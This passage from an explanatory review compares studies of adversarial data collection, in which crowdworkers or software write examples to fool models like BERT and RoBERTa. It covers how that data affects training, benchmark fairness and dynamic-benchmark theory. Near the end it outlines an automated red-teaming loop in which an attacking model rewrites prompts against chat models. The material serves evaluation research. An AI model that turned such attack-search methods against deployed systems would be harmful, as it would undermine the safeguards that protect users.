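Each condition produced 550 statements per round, or 11,000 in total. At least three other people labelled every statement, and workers with a model earned a bonus only for confirmed errors. All three conditions ran at the same time of day, and nobody could take part in more than one.

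The static model controls for changes in the writers. It was about as easy to fool in the last rounds as in the first, while the dynamic model became harder to fool. If the writers had become tired or less skilled, they should have fooled both models less often.

To compare the collections, Wallace and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each one and tested it on about 1,000 new statements that researchers had written about the same passages without trying to fool a model. For the first four rounds, the ordinary data from the no-model condition gave the highest accuracy. Its benefit then levelled off, and the dynamic data overtook it. After 20 rounds, the model trained on dynamic data was right 84.4% of the time and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was right about 79% of the time. The model trained on static data scored between the two.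 People were right 93.2% of the time.

The advantage was smaller for ALBERT, a newer model that no worker had attacked. It reached 85.8% with the dynamic data, 84.6% with the static data and 83.1% with the ordinary data. Each adversarial example also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, so it is fairer to compare 20 rounds of ordinary data with about 10 of adversarial data. Wallace and colleagues still consider the adversarial data better value, because the ordinary data had stopped helping much.

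#### Did the examples become more varied?

One worry about repeated rounds is that writers will concentrate on a few odd kinds of example. Wallace and colleagues found the opposite, but their measures are not equally convincing:

| | No model | Static model | Dynamic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of neighbouring words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
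| Average words per statement | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Similarity to the closest other statement | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |

The dynamic collection had 10% more word pairs than the ordinary one, but its statements were 20% longer, and longer statements contain more pairs even if the ideas are no more varied. The last row is better evidence because it measures how much wording each statement shares with its nearest neighbour. By this measure, workers wrote the most repetitive statements against the static model, perhaps because they could keep using a trick that the model was never trained to resist.

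Workers' sentence structure also became steadily more complex against the dynamic model but stayed about the same in the other two conditions. They apparently responded to the retraining, not just to having a model to fool.

### A randomised comparison

Kaushik and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about adversarial data. In their randomised experiment, 741 crowdworkers wrote questions to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA, or without a model to fool. The experiment had one round, and neither model changed during it.

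The researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, using only passages on which at least one question had fooled BERT. The first set contained the questions that had fooled BERT, the second a random selection from the group attacking BERT, and the third a random selection from the group with no model. All three sets had the same number of questions for each passage. The researchers then trained several models on these sets, with and without 23,100 existing questions.

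The next table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer when its training included the existing questions. The right-hand column gives the average of the published scores for twelve other question-answering datasets.

| Questions added to the training data | Questions people wrote to fool RoBERTa | Twelve other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 46.6% |
| Those that fooled BERT | 25.2% | 42.2% |
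| Random ones from people attacking BERT | 24.6% | 47.0% |
| Random ones from people with no model | 16.1% | 47.7% |

Training RoBERTa on the questions that fooled BERT improved its performance on other adversarial questions, from *Beat the AI*, but made it worse on the twelve datasets. Training it on randomly chosen questions from the same attackers helped almost as much with adversarial questions and did not hurt its performance on the twelve datasets. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

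When BERT was trained on the new questions alone, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on nine of the twelve datasets. The clearest exception was DROP, where adversarial questions often helped. The crowdworkers who wrote DROP's questions had to write ones that a model would get wrong, so DROP resembles the other adversarial tests.

#### Why the results point in opposite directions

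Attackers avoid the kinds of questions the model answers well, so the data they produce contains fewer of them. In a sample of 1,130 questions written without a model to attack, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who". In a sample of the same size drawn from all questions written to attack BERT, the counts were 103 and 182. Among 1,130 questions that fooled BERT, they were 50 and 159. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT gets less practice with dates and people, which ordinary users often ask about.

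Suppose training on adversarial questions raises a model's accuracy on unusual questions from 20% to 35% but lowers it on common ones from 70% to 60%. Whether its overall accuracy rises or falls then depends on the mix of questions in the test. Accuracy rises from 30% to 40% if 80% of the questions are unusual, but falls from 65% to 57.5% if only 10% are.

Invalid questions may also have contributed, since most questions were never checked. Writers' mistakes can count as model errors, so the questions that fooled BERT probably had more wrong answers than those in the random set, which would make them worse training data.

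This could help explain why Nie and colleagues found the reverse. With training sets of equal size, the model errors they collected were much more useful than their other examples, especially in later rounds. Other people had confirmed those errors, and the tests consisted of the same kind of example.

### How far the two studies disagree

| | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
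| Rounds | 1 | 20 |
| Retraining of the target | None | After every round, in one condition |
| Passages offered to workers | 10,000 | 10 |
| Adversarial training examples per passage | About 3 | About 700 |
| Checking | About a fifth of the questions | Every statement |
| Assignment of workers | Random | One condition each, with no mention of random assignment |
| Main tests | Other datasets | New statements about the same passages |

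The tasks also differed, so no single row can explain the different conclusions. But the results conflict less than they seem to, because Kaushik and colleagues stopped after one round, and ordinary data was also better in Wallace and colleagues' first four rounds. It may take many adversarial examples to cover a subject well, since a few difficult, unrelated ones give a model little to generalise from.

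Wallace and colleagues also tested their final models on two datasets about other texts. Models trained on each of the three collections were about as accurate there as the model they had started with. Neither study found that adversarial data makes a model more reliable on unfamiliar material. The 20 rounds produced a model that was better at ten passages. Covering 10,000 passages as densely would take about 7 million validated examples, though fewer might be enough if a model trained on many more passages also improved on new ones.

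### Why progress can stall

More rounds may not help, even if attackers are perfect. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) models the cycle mathematically. In the simplest version, developers train each new model on an equal mixture of the original data and the errors that attackers found in every earlier model.

If each model learns its training data perfectly, it never repeats an earlier model's mistake. Then no two models fail on the same input, so a majority vote among three models is always right.

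Training in practice leaves some errors. If each model may be wrong on a share ε of its training mixture, the vote among three models has an error of order ε², provided that the original data closely resemble the inputs that matter. With ε = 5%, that is about 0.25%, ignoring a constant factor. Shirali and colleagues prove that further rounds are not guaranteed to lower the error further, because models can forget, and a weakness fixed in one round can return later. Once the mixture has 20 equal parts, a model can fail on an entire part and still be wrong on only 5% of the whole.

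This proof describes the worst case, and real projects can do better. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, adversarial data kept improving the model after the third round, and accuracy began to level off only towards the twentieth. However, the theory assumes that attackers find a representative sample of all the model's errors, and real attackers don't.

The problem gets worse when people disagree about the right answers. A good model will contradict wrong labels, so these cases look like model errors, and each new round adds more of them to the training data. This is a realistic concern, because about half of the apparent errors in Nie and colleagues' last two rounds failed validation. Checking removes many such cases, but an organiser who skips it would increasingly train the model on writers' mistakes.

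Shirali and colleagues also analyse a design that combines the models from several separate collections before attackers start again. This design guarantees an error of order ε³, but the organiser has to run many more collections.

### Hard for one model, easier for another

Developers often use the collected examples to compare models as well as to train them. The comparison can be unfair to the model that people attacked. Suppose model A is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, and a benchmark keeps only those 10. Model A scores 0%. Model B is also wrong on 10 of the original questions, but only 4 of them are in the benchmark, so it scores 60%. Model C is wrong on 15, but only 3 of them are in the benchmark, so it scores 70% and ranks first, although it made the most errors on the full set.

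Something like this happened in Adversarial NLI. The next table shows the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa when trained only on ordinary sentence pairs. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Test set | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence pairs (MNLI) | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Round 1, written against BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| Round 2, written against RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| Round 3, written against RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

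BERT's score of zero is guaranteed, because the test contains only examples that this copy of BERT got wrong. RoBERTa does better than BERT on ordinary pairs but worse on the two rounds that people wrote against RoBERTa. The gap in the second round could be due to chance, since the test has only 1,000 examples, but the gap in the third is too large to be chance.

Training on all three rounds did not remove RoBERTa's disadvantage. It then scored 48.9% on the second round and 44.4% on the third, while XLNet, which nobody had attacked, scored 50.7% and 48.3%. RoBERTa led by 73.8% to 67.6% on the first round, so an organiser could have put either model first by choosing which round to test on.

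Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the problem with 18 models, using software instead of human attackers. The software repeatedly removed the test examples that simple classifiers could get right using one model's internal representations, leaving a set that was hard for that model. Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for almost all the models. On MNLI, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

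The order of the models changed with the model that did the filtering. Some of this instability is noise, because a few examples can change the order when all scores are close to chance. Almost every model fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model. Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same disadvantage in Adversarial NLI and in the *Beat the AI* questions, but these involved too few target models for a firm conclusion. The filter also tended to select examples on which people had disagreed about the label.

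Examples written against one model are often hard for others too. Most of the models Phang and colleagues tested did no better than chance on the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI. Kiela and colleagues mention that GPT-3, which was not used to collect the examples, was barely above chance when first shown only a few examples. Such a benchmark can reveal weaknesses that many models share, even if it is a poor way to rank those models.

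Having writers attack several copies of one model doesn't make the ranking fair to that model, because the copies have similar weaknesses. RoBERTa was still at a disadvantage after writers had faced several copies of it. Using a mixture of different types of model should be fairer, and organisers can also leave the attacked model out of the ranking.

### Newer models

These human experiments all used models from before 2022. Standard tests of whether one text follows from another have since become much easier for language models. *LOGicalThought* (2025) cites high scores for Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o with little prompting, but those scores don't establish how well the models do on Adversarial NLI. It also introduces harder statements that involve negation, implication and rules with exceptions. An older RoBERTa classifier's accuracy fell from 66–70% on the original statements to 49–53% on the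 new ones.

Old adversarial questions can become easier either because models have overcome the weakness or because they have trained on the published questions. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* mentions both explanations but can't separate them. A new round of attacks makes the second much less likely, because the new questions did not exist when the developer trained the model.

Software can now carry out much of the search. In *AdversaBench* (2026), an attacking model rewrites a prompt up to five times, and three judge models vote on whether the target has failed, with a fourth settling disagreements. People still directed part of the search by adding 15 starting prompts to the original 30 after a pilot run. The new prompts targeted weaknesses the pilot had revealed, such as reasoning about time and following strict formats. Because the search changes only the prompts, it doesn't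 show how retraining affects later attacks.

Developers of current chat models may change the training data, the safety filters and the model itself between versions. If attackers then succeed less often, retraining on their earlier attacks may not be the reason. To check, a developer can randomly assign some attackers to the old version, as in Wallace and colleagues' static condition, and others to a version that differs only in having been trained on the earlier attacks. The developer can then compare how many valid failures attackers in each group find per hour.
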